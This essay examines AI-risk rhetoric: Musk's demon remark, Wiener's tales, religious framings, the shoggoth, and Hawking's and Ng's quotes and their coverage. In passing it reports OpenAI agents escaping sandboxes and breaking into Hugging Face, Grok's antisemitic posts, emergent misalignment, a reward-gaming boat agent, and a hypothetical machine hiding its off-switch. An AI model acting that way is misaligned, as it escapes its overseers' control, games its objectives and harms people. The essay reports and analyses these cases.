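Musk was probably thinking of superintelligence, though he did not use the word at MIT. On August 3, he had recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014). In a second post, he hoped that humans were not just the "biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence. A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands control to a larger one. Musk had also joined a $40 million investment in the AI company Vicarious, and told CNBC in June that he wanted to keep an eye on the field.

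### What the headlines kept

Most people learned of the remark from headlines. Emerj, a firm that studies how businesses use AI, notes that the Washington Post and others reported it before MIT's video was online, and that many of their articles drew far more views than the video. Of twelve English-language headlines about the talk, seven mentioned a demon, the devil or Satan, three quoted the phrase "biggest existential threat", and none mentioned regulation.

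Some headlines went further than Musk. ITPro's *Elon Musk describes AI as 'summoning the devil'* changed his "demon" to "devil", and HotHardware's *Could It Be SATAN?!* changed it to "Satan". International Business Times' *Forget Islamist Militants Or Ebola* ranked AI above two of that autumn's biggest news stories.

The articles were usually more complete than their headlines. Live Science quoted the passage on oversight near the top, and even the article about Ebola mentioned that Musk wanted governments to start regulating AI. But Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'*, a copy of the Independent's report, omits both oversight and HAL. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, mentioned oversight only near the end and turned Musk's tentative support for it into a call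 for an international regulatory framework. Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* presented support for oversight as increasingly popular among scientists. CSER, a research center on existential risk at Cambridge whose advisory board Musk had joined, printed the whole passage.

Musk's call for oversight was arguably bigger news than the demon comparison, though readers can picture a demon more easily than a regulator. An article excerpted in ArtsJournal's *Why Elon Musk And Other Big Thinkers Are Worried About The Threat* calls oversight "anathema to Silicon Valley", and Musk was one of the valley's most famous businessmen.

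### The summoner, the pentagram and the demon

In Musk's comparison, the summoner is the developer, the demon is the AI, and the pentagram and holy water are the safeguards. The comparison fits well in two ways. The summoner wants a power he does not understand, and developers likewise train language models without being able to explain in detail how they work. The summoner also trusts his protections more than he should.

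Goethe's *Faust* (1808) has a good example of the second mistake. The devil Mephistopheles follows Faust home as a poodle and gets in only because one corner of the pentagram on the threshold is badly drawn. The pentagram then keeps him from leaving, and Faust is delighted to have caught him. But Mephistopheles has spirits sing Faust to sleep and orders a rat to gnaw through the pentagram. Yann LeCun complained of a similar flaw in the leaky sandboxes that failed to hold OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

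Other parts of the comparison are misleading. A demon is evil before anyone summons it, but the argument that general AI is dangerous does not assume that the machine hates anyone. Like LeCun, the psychologist Steven Pinker objects that stories of AI disaster "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". This is a fair objection to the demon comparison, but not to Stuart Russell's example of the coffee-fetching robot, which involves no malice.

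A demon also has a fixed character that the magician cannot improve. Developers shape an AI through training, can test it before release, and can retrain it if they dislike the result. They may do this badly, but they have far more influence over an AI than a magician has over a demon. AI also needs electricity and computer chips, which a demon does not, and governments can use both to limit it. If AI were like a demon, Musk's request for oversight would make little sense, since no sensible government would license people to summon demons.

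The comparison also differs from the real case in who gets harmed. The magician is usually the victim of his own mistake. If the developers of a superintelligence made a comparable one, it would harm both them and people who had never agreed to the experiment, which is a better reason for regulation than anything in the demon story.

### Servants that do what they are told

Half a century before Musk's visit, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener was already using magic to explain the danger of machines. Wiener founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he described checkers programs that learned from their own games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Although these programs were very narrow, they had already escaped what Wiener called the completely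 effective control of the people who made them.

Wiener's main worry was that machines would act faster than people could follow, so people "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". In his example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsalable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine trained on war games could win a real war on points at the cost of the country's survival, if nobody had included that survival in the definition of victory.

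He illustrated this with three tales, which he retold at greater length in his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.*

| Tale | What the person does | What goes wrong | Does the magic mean harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fisherman and the jinni, from the *Arabian Nights* | Opens a sealed jar that he has pulled from the sea | The jinni has vowed to kill whoever frees him | Yes |
| "The Monkey's Paw", by W. W. Jacobs | Wishes for £200 | His son dies in a factory accident, and the company pays him £200 | Perhaps |
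| "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", by Goethe | Orders a broom to fetch water | He has forgotten the words that stop it and nearly drowns | No |

In the book, Wiener wrote that magic is literal-minded and gives you "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". In the 1960 paper, he concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they must be sure that its purpose is the one they "really desire and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

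Two of the tales fit this lesson badly. The jinni is a murderous prisoner rather than a literal-minded servant, which makes him much closer to Musk's demon, although the fisherman does manage to contain him by tricking him back into the jar. The monkey's paw grants the wish as asked, but a holy man enchanted it to prove that defying fate is foolish, so the wishes were always going to end in misery. A merely literal servant would look for the easiest way to get £200, and that would seldom involve killing the son.

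The broom fits best because its only purpose is to carry water. The apprentice is in danger because he started it without knowing how to stop it. Wiener omits the part of Goethe's poem where the apprentice chops the broom in half with an axe and then has two brooms fetching water.

The broom lacks foresight, so it never tries to stop the apprentice from finding the right words. A broom that could plan ahead would see that the spell book could be used to stop it from carrying water, and would hide the book. To the apprentice, that broom would look very much like a demon, though it would still want only to carry water. The broom fits Steve Omohundro and Russell's argument better than the demon does because it explains why a machine would resist being stopped, while the demon describes only how that resistance might feel to the people trying to stop it.

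The demon is a better comparison than the broom in one respect. Training might leave a language model pursuing something that no one asked for, and a summoner also has to deal with purposes he did not choose, whereas the broom does exactly what its master ordered. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face seemed more like the broom, because they apparently did it for the sake of a test.

### Religion and ridicule

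Many people laughed at Musk. The Daily Dot told readers to get their hooded robes and blood chalices ready for Halloween. On Slashdot's *Elon Musk Warns Against Unleashing Artificial Intelligence "Demon"* (2014), a reader asked whether people should fear powerful computers because "Mikey" had lost control of some mops and brooms, a reference to Mickey Mouse as the sorcerer's apprentice in Disney's *Fantasia*. Wiener had used the same story to make a serious point about machines that run faster than people can correct them.

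A more serious complaint is that talk of demons draws attention away from existing harm. The investor Roger McNamee, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?*, called worry about AI irrelevant in a world of mass surveillance and unwinnable wars. The law professor Ryan Calo, in Stanford CIS's *Elon Musk's Freak-Out Over Killer Robots Distracts from Our Real AI Problems*, found it interesting to hear Musk talk about AI killing everyone "when a person died in a car he built that was self-driving". This is a reasonable criticism of Musk's priorities, but it doesn't show that he was wrong about superintelligence.

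Scholars of religion take the language more seriously than the comedians do. Robert Geraci coined the term "Apocalyptic AI" for a set of beliefs he found in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Ray Kurzweil. *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* (Geraci and Robinson, 2019) lists these beliefs: mind and body are separate; people suffer because their bodies learn slowly and then die; and a glorious world of computation will replace this one, which people will enter by uploading their minds into machines. Geraci argues that the structure comes from Jewish and Christian apocalypses, which promised the faithful a new world and new bodies. In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Apocalypse?*, he says that believers "slide out God" and put some cosmic law of science in his place.

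Most of this is hopeful, while Musk's demon expresses fear. Beth Singler, a Zurich scholar of religion and AI, places both in one tradition. In Marketplace's *For many AI is a religious experience* (2023), she cites "godlike AI" and Musk's demon as examples of people using familiar religious terms to describe a fear of losing control. AI researchers have also drawn on religion and myth. The MIT Press Reader's *A Demon in a Box?* describes a panel at a 1977 AI conference where Marvin Minsky, Herbert Simon and others began the history of their field with Hephaestus and the golem. They added, jokingly, that several AI scientists traced their ancestry to the rabbi who made the golem of Prague.

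The oddest example comes from LessWrong, a forum devoted to rational thinking. In 2010 a user called Roko imagined a future superintelligence that would punish everyone who had known it might exist but had not helped build it. Members compared this superintelligence to the God they had heard about in Sunday school. The forum's founder, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, banned discussion of the idea and said it had caused some readers psychological damage.

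One can reply that Musk's point may be sound even if his image is lurid. Without the demon, his remark is an engineering claim that developers may build something very powerful before they know how to control it, and may trust their safeguards too much. Evidence can count for or against that claim.

The religious comparison is stronger when applied to predictions. In *The Eschatological Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Singler and Watts (2024) observe that AGI always seems to lie in the future, so AI can be seen as a "millenarian project", like a sect waiting for the second coming. Believers who keep moving the date deserve suspicion, but AI, unlike most such sects, has produced a great deal since 2014 that anyone can use and test.

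### Musk as a summoner

Emerj's *This Might Be the Real Tragedy About Elon Musk's Fears* recounts that Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute a few months after his warning at MIT. In December 2015 he helped to found OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory, and argued that the best defense against misuse of AI was to make it available to as many people as possible. That might stop one company from monopolizing AI, but it would not make AI easier to control, which was the problem his demon comparison described. Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and later sued the company, accusing it of abandoning its original mission.

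In March 2023 Musk signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful models for six months. He registered his own AI company, xAI, the same month. He said that xAI would build a "maximally curious" AI, and that this would be good for humanity because people are more interesting than empty planets. But an AI could find people interesting and still harm them, as scientists do with mice in experiments.

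Musk's company xAI trains its chatbot, Grok, at a data center in Memphis called Colossus, like the computer in D. F. Jones's novel. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler on Musk's social network, X. xAI blamed instructions that told Grok not to be afraid of offending people and to reflect the tone of the posts it was answering. Grok had followed the instructions too closely, so Wiener's tales explain the episode better than Musk's does.

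Musk has not withdrawn the warning. On Joe Rogan's podcast in February 2025, he put the chance that AI would annihilate humanity at about 20%. When he presented a new version of Grok that July, he said he had somewhat reconciled himself to the possibility of AI turning out badly, because he would at least like to be alive to see it. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year or the next, and advised people to be optimists even at the risk of being wrong.

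Musk may have meant what he said at MIT but expected others to build superintelligence anyway and preferred to be among them. That is a simpler explanation than insincerity. But every other developer can reason the same way, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

### The shoggoth and the creature

Chatbots prompted a newer comparison to a monster. In December 2022 a Twitter user called Tetraspace drew a language model as a shoggoth, a shapeless mass of eyes and tentacles from H. P. Lovecraft's *At the Mountains of Madness* (1936). A second drawing showed the same creature with a small smiley-face mask, which stood for the training on people's ratings that makes a chatbot polite. The picture became a popular joke among AI researchers. In 2023 Tetraspace told the New York Times that the picture meant language models might work in ways quite unlike human thought, not that they were evil.

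This makes the shoggoth a better image than the demon for one particular worry, that a model's polite behavior reveals little about the rest of it. There is some evidence that the polite behavior can give way. Jan Betley and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o to write insecure computer code and found that it then sometimes gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code (*Emergent Misalignment*, 2025). But the drawing also suggests a true self behind the mask, for which there is much less evidence. Before the polite training, a model can continue a sermon or a ransom note equally well, and it is hard to say which would show its true self. The shoggoth also keeps the plot of the demon story, since Lovecraft's shoggoths eventually rebel against the beings that made them as slaves.

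In his October 2025 essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, deliberately did not specify what kind of monster he meant. He remembered being afraid as a child of shapes in his dark bedroom, then turning on the light and seeing only clothes on a chair. With AI, he wrote, people turn on the light and find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

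Clark's own example is less mysterious. In 2016, when he worked at OpenAI, researchers trained a program to play a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for points. The boat found a lagoon where it could circle, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but it scored higher than human players usually did. The case resembles the sorcerer's apprentice because the program, which was narrow, did exactly what its makers had rewarded.

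"Creature" is still accurate in one sense, because developers grow these systems through training and then have to study the result. But it also suggests a living thing with feelings, and the boat example is not evidence of feelings. David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, ignored the comparison to a living thing and accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". His accusation did not answer Clark's argument, just as the jokes about chalices had not answered Musk's.

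### People who mean it literally

Some people take the demon literally. Reddit users have claimed that God or Satan speaks to them through ChatGPT. The English writer Paul Kingsnorth, a convert to Orthodox Christianity, suggested in a 2023 essay that some spiritual being might be using the internet and AI to enter the world. Singler, who mentions Musk's demon in an interview with Farsight, a magazine about the future, describes a "spectrum between metaphorical and metaphysical" and says that nobody can prove where a given interpretation lies.

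The literal claim that a chatbot is possessed needs different evidence from the metaphor. Researchers can test whether an AI agent will break out of its sandbox or resist a shutdown, but they have no test for possession. A chatbot that talks like a demon is weak evidence of possession, since it has learned from centuries of writing about demons.

The investor Peter Thiel turned the religious language against people who warn about AI. In private lectures in San Francisco in the autumn of 2025, he suggested that the Antichrist might come to power by promising to save the world from dangers such as AI.

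## What Stephen Hawking and Andrew Ng said, and how they are quoted

Less than six weeks after Elon Musk spoke at MIT about demons, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". Early in 2015 the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars, and this became the usual reply. People still quote the two remarks as opposing views, but few mention that Hawking was answering a question about his typing software, or that Ng was explaining his choice of research topic.

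### An article prompted by a film

Hawking had written about AI seven months earlier, in an Independent article whose headline begins with his name. He wrote it with fellow scientists Stuart Russell, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist. The occasion was *Transcendence*, a film in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher whose wife uploads his mind to a computer. The four warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history".

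They also thought AI might help people end war, disease and poverty. The most immediate risk they described was weapons that choose their own targets, which armies were already considering. Somewhat later, AI might bring the economy both great wealth and great dislocation. Further ahead, machines might repeatedly improve their own design, as I. J. Good had suggested in 1965, until they could outsmart financial markets and manipulate political leaders. The four wrote that the effect of AI depends in the short term on who controls it, and in the long term on "whether it can be controlled at all".

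They complained that hardly anybody was preparing. They compared this to learning that an alien civilization would arrive in a few decades and simply promising to leave the lights on. The comparison assumes that AI of this kind is coming, which many skeptics dispute. But Hawking and his co-authors asked only for more research, and they named four institutes that were doing some, including one that Tegmark had co-founded.

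### The question about the typing software

Hawking had motor neurone disease and spoke through a computer. In 2014 Intel gave him a new system, with software from SwiftKey, a British company known for its phone keyboard. The software learned how he wrote and suggested his next word. When the BBC asked him about it that December, he said that the primitive forms of AI developed so far had proved very useful, but he feared a machine that could match or surpass humans. According to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he expected it to "re-design itself at an ever increasing rate". Humans, held back by slow biological evolution, "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

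So his answer already distinguished narrow from general AI. The "primitive" kind included the program that guessed his next word as he typed, and the "full" kind would be AGI or superintelligence. The BBC quoted "full" near the top of its story but left it out of the headline. The BBC's video of the interview, *Stephen Hawking*, has "AI could spell end of the human race" in its headline, and The Independent's *Stephen Hawking* has "AI could be the end of humanity". Taken literally, "AI" in both headlines also covers the primitive kind, including the software he used to type the warning.

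The contrast has also become less clear since then. Large language models predict what comes next in a text too, so Hawking's example of harmless, primitive AI was distantly related to the chatbots that later led journalists to revisit his warning.

The BBC balanced Hawking's view with that of Rollo Carpenter, who created the chatbot Cleverbot. Carpenter believed that people would remain in charge "for a decently long time", but he expected full AI within a few decades. He also thought nobody could know whether a machine that exceeded human intelligence would help people infinitely, ignore them or destroy them. Hawking later used almost the same words in a speech that Computerworld reported. Both men therefore saw the same possible outcomes, though Carpenter was more optimistic.

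In October 2015, Hawking explained to users of the website Reddit why a machine would harm people. He wrote that the real risk "isn't malice but competence", according to the World Economic Forum's *Stephen Hawking* (2015). He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who has nothing against ants but floods an anthill that is in the way. This is the same argument as Russell's about the coffee-fetching robot, and it does not require a machine that turns evil. Hawking also told Reddit's users to distrust anyone who claimed to know whether human-level AI would arrive in their lifetimes. He wanted research on making it safe to begin at once, because that work might take decades.

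### "Either the best, or the worst"

On October 19, 2016, Hawking opened the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research institute at Cambridge. He said that historians mostly study "the history of stupidity", so studying the future of intelligence was a welcome change. He believed that there was no deep difference between what a brain and a computer could achieve, and that computers could therefore, in theory, match and exceed human intelligence.

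In the transcript in the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, Hawking gave roughly equal attention to AI's benefits and dangers. He hoped that AI would help to eradicate disease and poverty and undo some of the damage that industrialization had done to nature. He feared autonomous weapons, economic disruption, new ways for the few to oppress the many, and an AI with a will that conflicted with ours. He concluded that powerful AI would be either the best or the worst thing ever to happen to humanity, and added, "We do not yet know which."

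ShortList's *Stephen Hawking believes A.I. could be the worst thing to happen* included only the negative half of Hawking's statement in its headline. Silicon UK's *AI Is ‘Either The Best Or The Worst Thing’ For Humanity* included both halves but described Hawking as having "mellowed". He had not, since the 2014 Independent article had already called AI potentially the best or worst thing to happen to humanity. His speech would seem milder only when compared with the BBC's headline.

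Hawking's last book, *Brief Answers to the Big Questions*, came out in October 2018, seven months after his death. Mind Matters' *Stephen Hawking and the AI Apocalypse* (2018) quotes a review by the science writer Michael Brooks, who found the book's remarks on AI "curiously prosaic". One of them was that AI could open up advances in every area of science and society but would also bring dangers. The World Economic Forum's *These were Stephen Hawking's last bold predictions on AI, superhumans, and aliens* (2018) began with his call for regulation and his warning that AI could develop "a will of its own". SuperSummary's study guide *Brief Answers to the Big Questions* quotes one of the book's more striking lines, about machines whose intelligence exceeds ours "by more than ours exceeds that of snails".

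### An old quotation as news

Retelling has made Hawking sound more certain than he was. In November 2017 he told Wired that he feared AI might replace humans altogether. Price (2017), in *Stephen Hawking Sounds the Alarm on Artificial Intelligence*, reported this as a belief that robots "will actually replace humanity completely" one day.

On May 1, 2023, the New York Post ran a story about the BBC interview, which was then more than eight years old. The copy in RICentral's *Stephen Hawking warned AI could mean the 'end of the human race'* makes the interview's age clear, with a headline that starts with "Flashback" and text that gives the year as 2014. The new developments were ChatGPT's fame and an open letter about the risks of AI, signed by Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The fact-checking site Snopes (2023) confirmed that the quotation was Hawking's, but in that setting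 a reader could easily mistake his warning about a machine that did not exist for a judgment on ChatGPT.

Less careful writers left out Hawking's doubt. The headline of Jones's 2024 LADbible article, *Professor Stephen Hawking believed AI would bring about the end of humanity*, changes his "could" to "would". Jones also misdates the interview to 2012 and says that Hawking "knew the dangers of generative AI", the kind that produces text and pictures, although Hawking died more than four years before ChatGPT came out.

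### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng had much more practical experience of AI. He took part in a Google project that, according to OODA Loop's *Do we think the world is better off with more or less* (2023), trained a neural network for three days on millions of unlabeled YouTube images. The network could then pick out cats, though nobody had taught it what a cat was. He also taught at Stanford and co-founded the online education company Coursera. By February 2015, when a reporter asked him about Musk's and Hawking's warnings, he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu.

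In the interview, which survives on Splinter as *The case against killer robots*, Ng said that he saw no realistic path from the software he and his colleagues wrote to software that would "turn evil". When the reporter asked whether he foresaw sentient AI in 40 years, Ng answered that human-level AI would need significantly different algorithms. He said translation programs had processed nearly all the text that existed in both English and Chinese, far more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated worse than people. The reporter pointed out that this did not answer the question about 40 years.

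Ng then compared working on evil AI to working on overpopulation and pollution on Mars. Those problems might be killing people there in hundreds of years, after Mars has been colonized, but he said it isn't productive to work on them now. Evil AI might be hundreds or thousands of years off, he said, "so far away that I don't know how to productively work on that". He was more worried that machines would displace workers faster than industrialization had.

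The comparison soon became shorter. *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated* (brintmontgomery, 2023) quotes a version from later in 2015 that already has "a race of killer robots in the far future". At a San Francisco conference on March 9, 2016, Ng said, "Worrying about killer robots today is like worrying about overpopulation on Mars." He no longer mentioned centuries or gave his reason, that he could think of no productive work to do. *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016) reports that he did not object to committees on the subject but did not want to serve on one. He expected AI to replace jobs within a couple of years and suggested a basic income or, if Americans were not ready for that, paying people to study. A year later he told the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) that hype about evil AI was covering up the more serious problem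 of lost jobs.

"Killer robots" was an unfortunate phrase, because campaigners use it for autonomous weapons, which do not need human-level intelligence. *AI's Promise and Risks* (Blumenthal, Parasiliti and Wyne, 2017) describes a letter from 116 technology leaders who wanted the United Nations to ban such weapons, then quotes Ng as a less concerned observer. His joke about Mars does not address the letter's concern. Ng's opinions about military AI do not depend on how far off the technology is. In February 2025, he said he was glad that Google had dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons.

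### Does the Mars argument work?

Written out, the argument of the 2015 interview is roughly this:

1. AI that could threaten humanity is probably centuries away.
2. Nobody can do useful work now on a problem so far off.
3. A researcher should work on problems where useful work is possible.
4. So Ng should not work on preventing AI from turning evil.

Ng had good evidence in 2015 that human-level AI was not close, but hardly any that it was centuries away. If the field was missing an idea, somebody might find it in a hundred years or the following week. Russell likes to recall that on September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the extraction of power from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction the next day. The example is selective, since advocates of fusion power have been waiting for decades, and even Szilard's idea took nine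 years to become a working reactor. These cases are a reason to distrust confident predictions that a technology is either close or far away.

Even if Ng was right that the problem is centuries away, the distance alone would not settle when to start working on it. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, imagines astronomers in 2019 discovering an asteroid that will hit the earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to act, because nobody could know how long a defense would take to build. The time left before work must start is the time until the problem arrives minus the time needed to solve it. If dangerous AI is 60 years away and making it safe takes 20, people can wait 40 years, but if making it safe takes 70, they are already ten years late. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*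 makes the same point against the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who had treated anything more than 25 years off as beyond the foreseeable horizon.

This reply is older than the Mars analogy. The Conversation, in a response to Hawking's interview, quotes the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff, who wrote in 1967 that there was "no prospect of very intelligent machines in the near future". He still wanted many people to think about the dangers before they arose, because he expected AI to arrive suddenly, perhaps within a month, before anyone had practice with it. Progress has been much more gradual, which supports Ng's argument, since researchers have been able to study weaker systems first.

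The asteroid comparison is a weaker reply to Ng's claim that there was nothing useful to do. Astronomers can calculate an orbit and engineers know how to build rockets, but in 2015 nobody knew what an AGI would look like. In *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns*, an online discussion from that year ("UFAI" means unfriendly AI), one participant who had looked into the field thought Ng's complaint was accurate in the ordinary sense of "productive". Some of the later history also supports Ng's claim, because much of the early theory concerned machines that rank every plan by a single number, and language models do not work that way.

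But productive work did turn out to be possible. In 2017, little more than two years after Ng's interview, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to give machines goals that are hard to write down as a formula. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 answers, which took less than an hour of a person's time. The researchers had AI safety partly in mind, and OpenAI later used the same basic method to make ChatGPT helpful and polite, though the method does not guarantee that a model has the right goals.

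Russell also objects to the choice of Mars. The comparison sounds absurd because nobody was moving billions of people there, while governments and companies were already spending enormous sums on more capable AI. He prefers to compare AI research to a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what anyone would breathe.

Ng's and Russell's Mars analogies differ in how quickly the danger arrives. Overpopulation would develop over generations, so the colonists could notice it and respond, while a lack of air would kill them on arrival. Ng's analogy fits a danger that grows slowly after AGI exists, and Russell's fits one that is present from the first day, when it may be too late to correct the machine. Neither analogy is evidence about which kind of danger AI poses.

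Ng's conclusion was narrower than the quotation suggests. He was explaining what he worked on and did not object to others forming committees. Hawking and his co-authors had asked only that somebody do the research.

### Ng since 2023

Ng's argument changed in 2023. That May, leading AI researchers and executives signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Capital's *Inteligenţa artificială nu prezintă un „risc semnificativ” pentru dispariția umană* reports that Ng replied on Twitter that he struggled to see how AI could pose any meaningful risk of extinction. He accepted that AI brought other risks, including bias, inaccurate answers, lost jobs and concentrated power, and asked his followers for their views. This was a stronger claim than his comparison with overpopulation on Mars, which allowed that the danger could eventually arise.

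He also described a small experiment in his newsletter that December. He gave GPT-4 access to a pretend function that would start a nuclear war, told it to reduce carbon emissions and reminded it that humans were the main cause of them. The model never called the function, however he phrased the request, and suggested measures such as a publicity campaign instead. This is decent evidence that a chatbot would not act like Colossus, the fictional computer that takes over the world to prevent war. It is weaker evidence about AI agents that work for hours on a hard task, where the harmful step may be much less obvious than starting a nuclear war.

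By then Ng was mainly criticizing regulation. He told a US Senate forum in 2023 that the extinction warnings were science fiction, and he repeated this in September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). He supports open models, which anyone can download and run, and he fears that rules meant to prevent extinction would suppress them.

In The Batch's *New Year Special! Hopes for 2026* (2026), Ng proposes a way to test claims about AGI. He complains that "AGI" has become a term of hype. He defines it as AI that can do any intellectual task a human can, and says that companies that promise it within months have usually adopted a lower standard. In his "Turing-AGI Test", a judge would invent several days of remote work that the machine could not have prepared for. For example, the machine might train as a call-center operator and then take calls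 while receiving feedback. To pass, it would have to do the job as well as a skilled person.

The surprise is an advantage over published tests, which developers can tune their models to pass. But a machine that passed in the call center would have shown only that it could do one job, and Ng's definition requires it to do every job. The test would need many judges with different ideas of work. In February, Ng said AGI was still decades away, according to PYMNTS's *AI Pioneer Andrew Ng Expects Decades-Long Wait For AGI*.

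The warnings of September 2026 dismayed Andrew Ng. In NDTV's *Much More Science Fiction Than Science*, he calls them a new "wave of PR", though he grants that AI's hacking abilities are a real risk. At a conference in New Delhi in October, he said companies have three motives for talking about the end of the world: it attracts attention, it persuades investors that the technology is powerful, and it encourages governments to block cheaper rivals. In NDTV Profit's *A Ridiculous Statement For Any Business To Make* (2026), he also regards the behavior of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face as a set of engineering problems, and praises OpenAI for taking the security of its agents more seriously.

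| Subject | Ng in 2015–2017 | Ng in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Evil AI in hundreds or thousands of years, if ever | AGI in decades |
| Reason to dismiss the danger | Too far off for useful work | Technology "just doesn't work that way", and companies profit from fear |
| Jobs | The bigger worry | Companies also use talk of job loss for publicity |
| Controlling AI | No productive work that he could see | "Important engineering work to be done" |

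The last row matters most for the Mars argument. Ng still rejects the idea of an AI with a will or a soul, but he no longer thinks that engineers have nothing to do. His view of jobs has also shifted. In 2017 he complained that stories about evil AI distracted people from unemployment, but now he groups the two fears together. The AI Corner, a newsletter, reports that he has been explaining why companies keep hiring engineers despite the predictions, though he may still expect many workers to need retraining.

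Ng has a financial stake in the debate, since he invests in AI start-ups that strict rules would hurt. His better argument is a comparison with aviation. He said in New Delhi that nobody can control an airplane perfectly, but engineers made flying safe by repeatedly finding and fixing problems. Russell uses aviation to argue for the opposite policy. In the Hindustan Times' *AGI will improve life, but it still several major breakthroughs away*, he says that a company should have to show that its product is safe before releasing it, as with air travel. Aviation does both, since regulators certify an airliner before it carries passengers and investigators study crashes afterward. Learning from crashes works because nearly all of humanity survives each one and can fix the cause. Ng and Russell's real disagreement is over whether that would also be true of the worst accident with a very capable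 AI. Russell also thinks that AGI is several major breakthroughs away, so they don't disagree about dates.

In New Delhi Ng added that nobody blames a hammer for a dent in the wall, so people should hold the humans behind an AI responsible and not accept "my rogue AI did it" as an excuse. He is right about responsibility, but that doesn't show that an AI is as easy to control as a hammer. A dog is much harder to control, and its owner is still responsible for its bites.

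### The physicist and the practitioner

Before Ng joined the argument, journalists were already contrasting Hawking with people who built AI, as the BBC did with Carpenter. In a news item for Imperial College London, Ingram followed Hawking's warning with a video by Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher there, whom he presented as one of many academics with a "less pessimistic outlook". The reporter who interviewed Ng in 2015 drew a sharper contrast, describing Ng as somebody who built AI for a living and Musk and Hawking as "not intimately familiar with today's technologies". Ng's Mars joke was as short and memorable as Hawking's line, and the two were easy to quote in one paragraph.

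Experts as well as outsiders have worried about AI, though the pairing of Hawking with Ng suggests that only outsiders do. Russell, who co-wrote the field's standard textbook, was one of Hawking's co-authors in the Independent. According to the interview with Ng, Demis Hassabis had made an ethics board a condition of selling DeepMind to Google. Russell points out that Alan Turing, Norbert Wiener and Marvin Minsky raised concerns about AI, and that it would be odd to call them unqualified. Ng certainly knew better than Hawking what software could do in 2015, but Hawking's only claim about existing software was that it was useful.

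Ng and Hawking were discussing different machines. Ng said in 2015 that the programs he worked on would not turn evil. Hawking was talking about a hypothetical machine at least as intelligent as a human, and gave no date for it. On Reddit that October, he also said that malice was not the problem. Both men had more immediate economic concerns. Ng expected AI to take people's jobs, and Hawking told Reddit users that technology seemed to be driving inequality.

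Hawking and Ng could both have been right in 2015. Full AI might be extremely dangerous and also so distant that an engineer at Baidu had more useful things to work on. Their positions have conflicted since 2023, because Ng now denies that there is any meaningful risk of extinction. He attributes the warnings to companies that spread fear to raise money and crush competitors, but this does not fit Hawking, who had no AI company and asked for research that hardly anyone was then funding.

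## What surveys and open letters show about expert opinion

Quoting Stephen Hawking or Andrew Ng to settle whether AI is dangerous is an appeal to authority. The argument is that a claim is probably true because someone who ought to know believes it. Such arguments are often good. Few drivers could calculate whether a bridge will carry a truck, but they can trust an engineer who says it will. She has studied bridges, nobody chose her because of her answer, most other engineers would agree with her, and most bridges built on such advice have stayed up.

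A good appeal to authority therefore needs relevant expertise, fair sampling, some agreement and a record of accurate judgment. Appeals to expert opinion about general AI meet each condition only in part. They can show whether a worry is common among people who understand the technology, but experts cannot estimate the chance of extinction with anything like the confidence of an engineer calculating a load.

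### Experts on a machine that nobody has built

Nobody has worked with a superintelligence, so every expert on it is an expert on a related subject. Ng knows what programs can do and how hard they are to improve. Hawking could say whether physics forbids a machine that outthinks a brain, but not how soon anyone might build one. A philosopher such as Nick Bostrom can check whether a frightening conclusion follows from its premises. Forecasters have practice in estimating probabilities and checking their accuracy, though mostly for events a few years away. Estimating the chance of extinction depends on all these kinds of expertise and also on predicting how companies and governments would behave.

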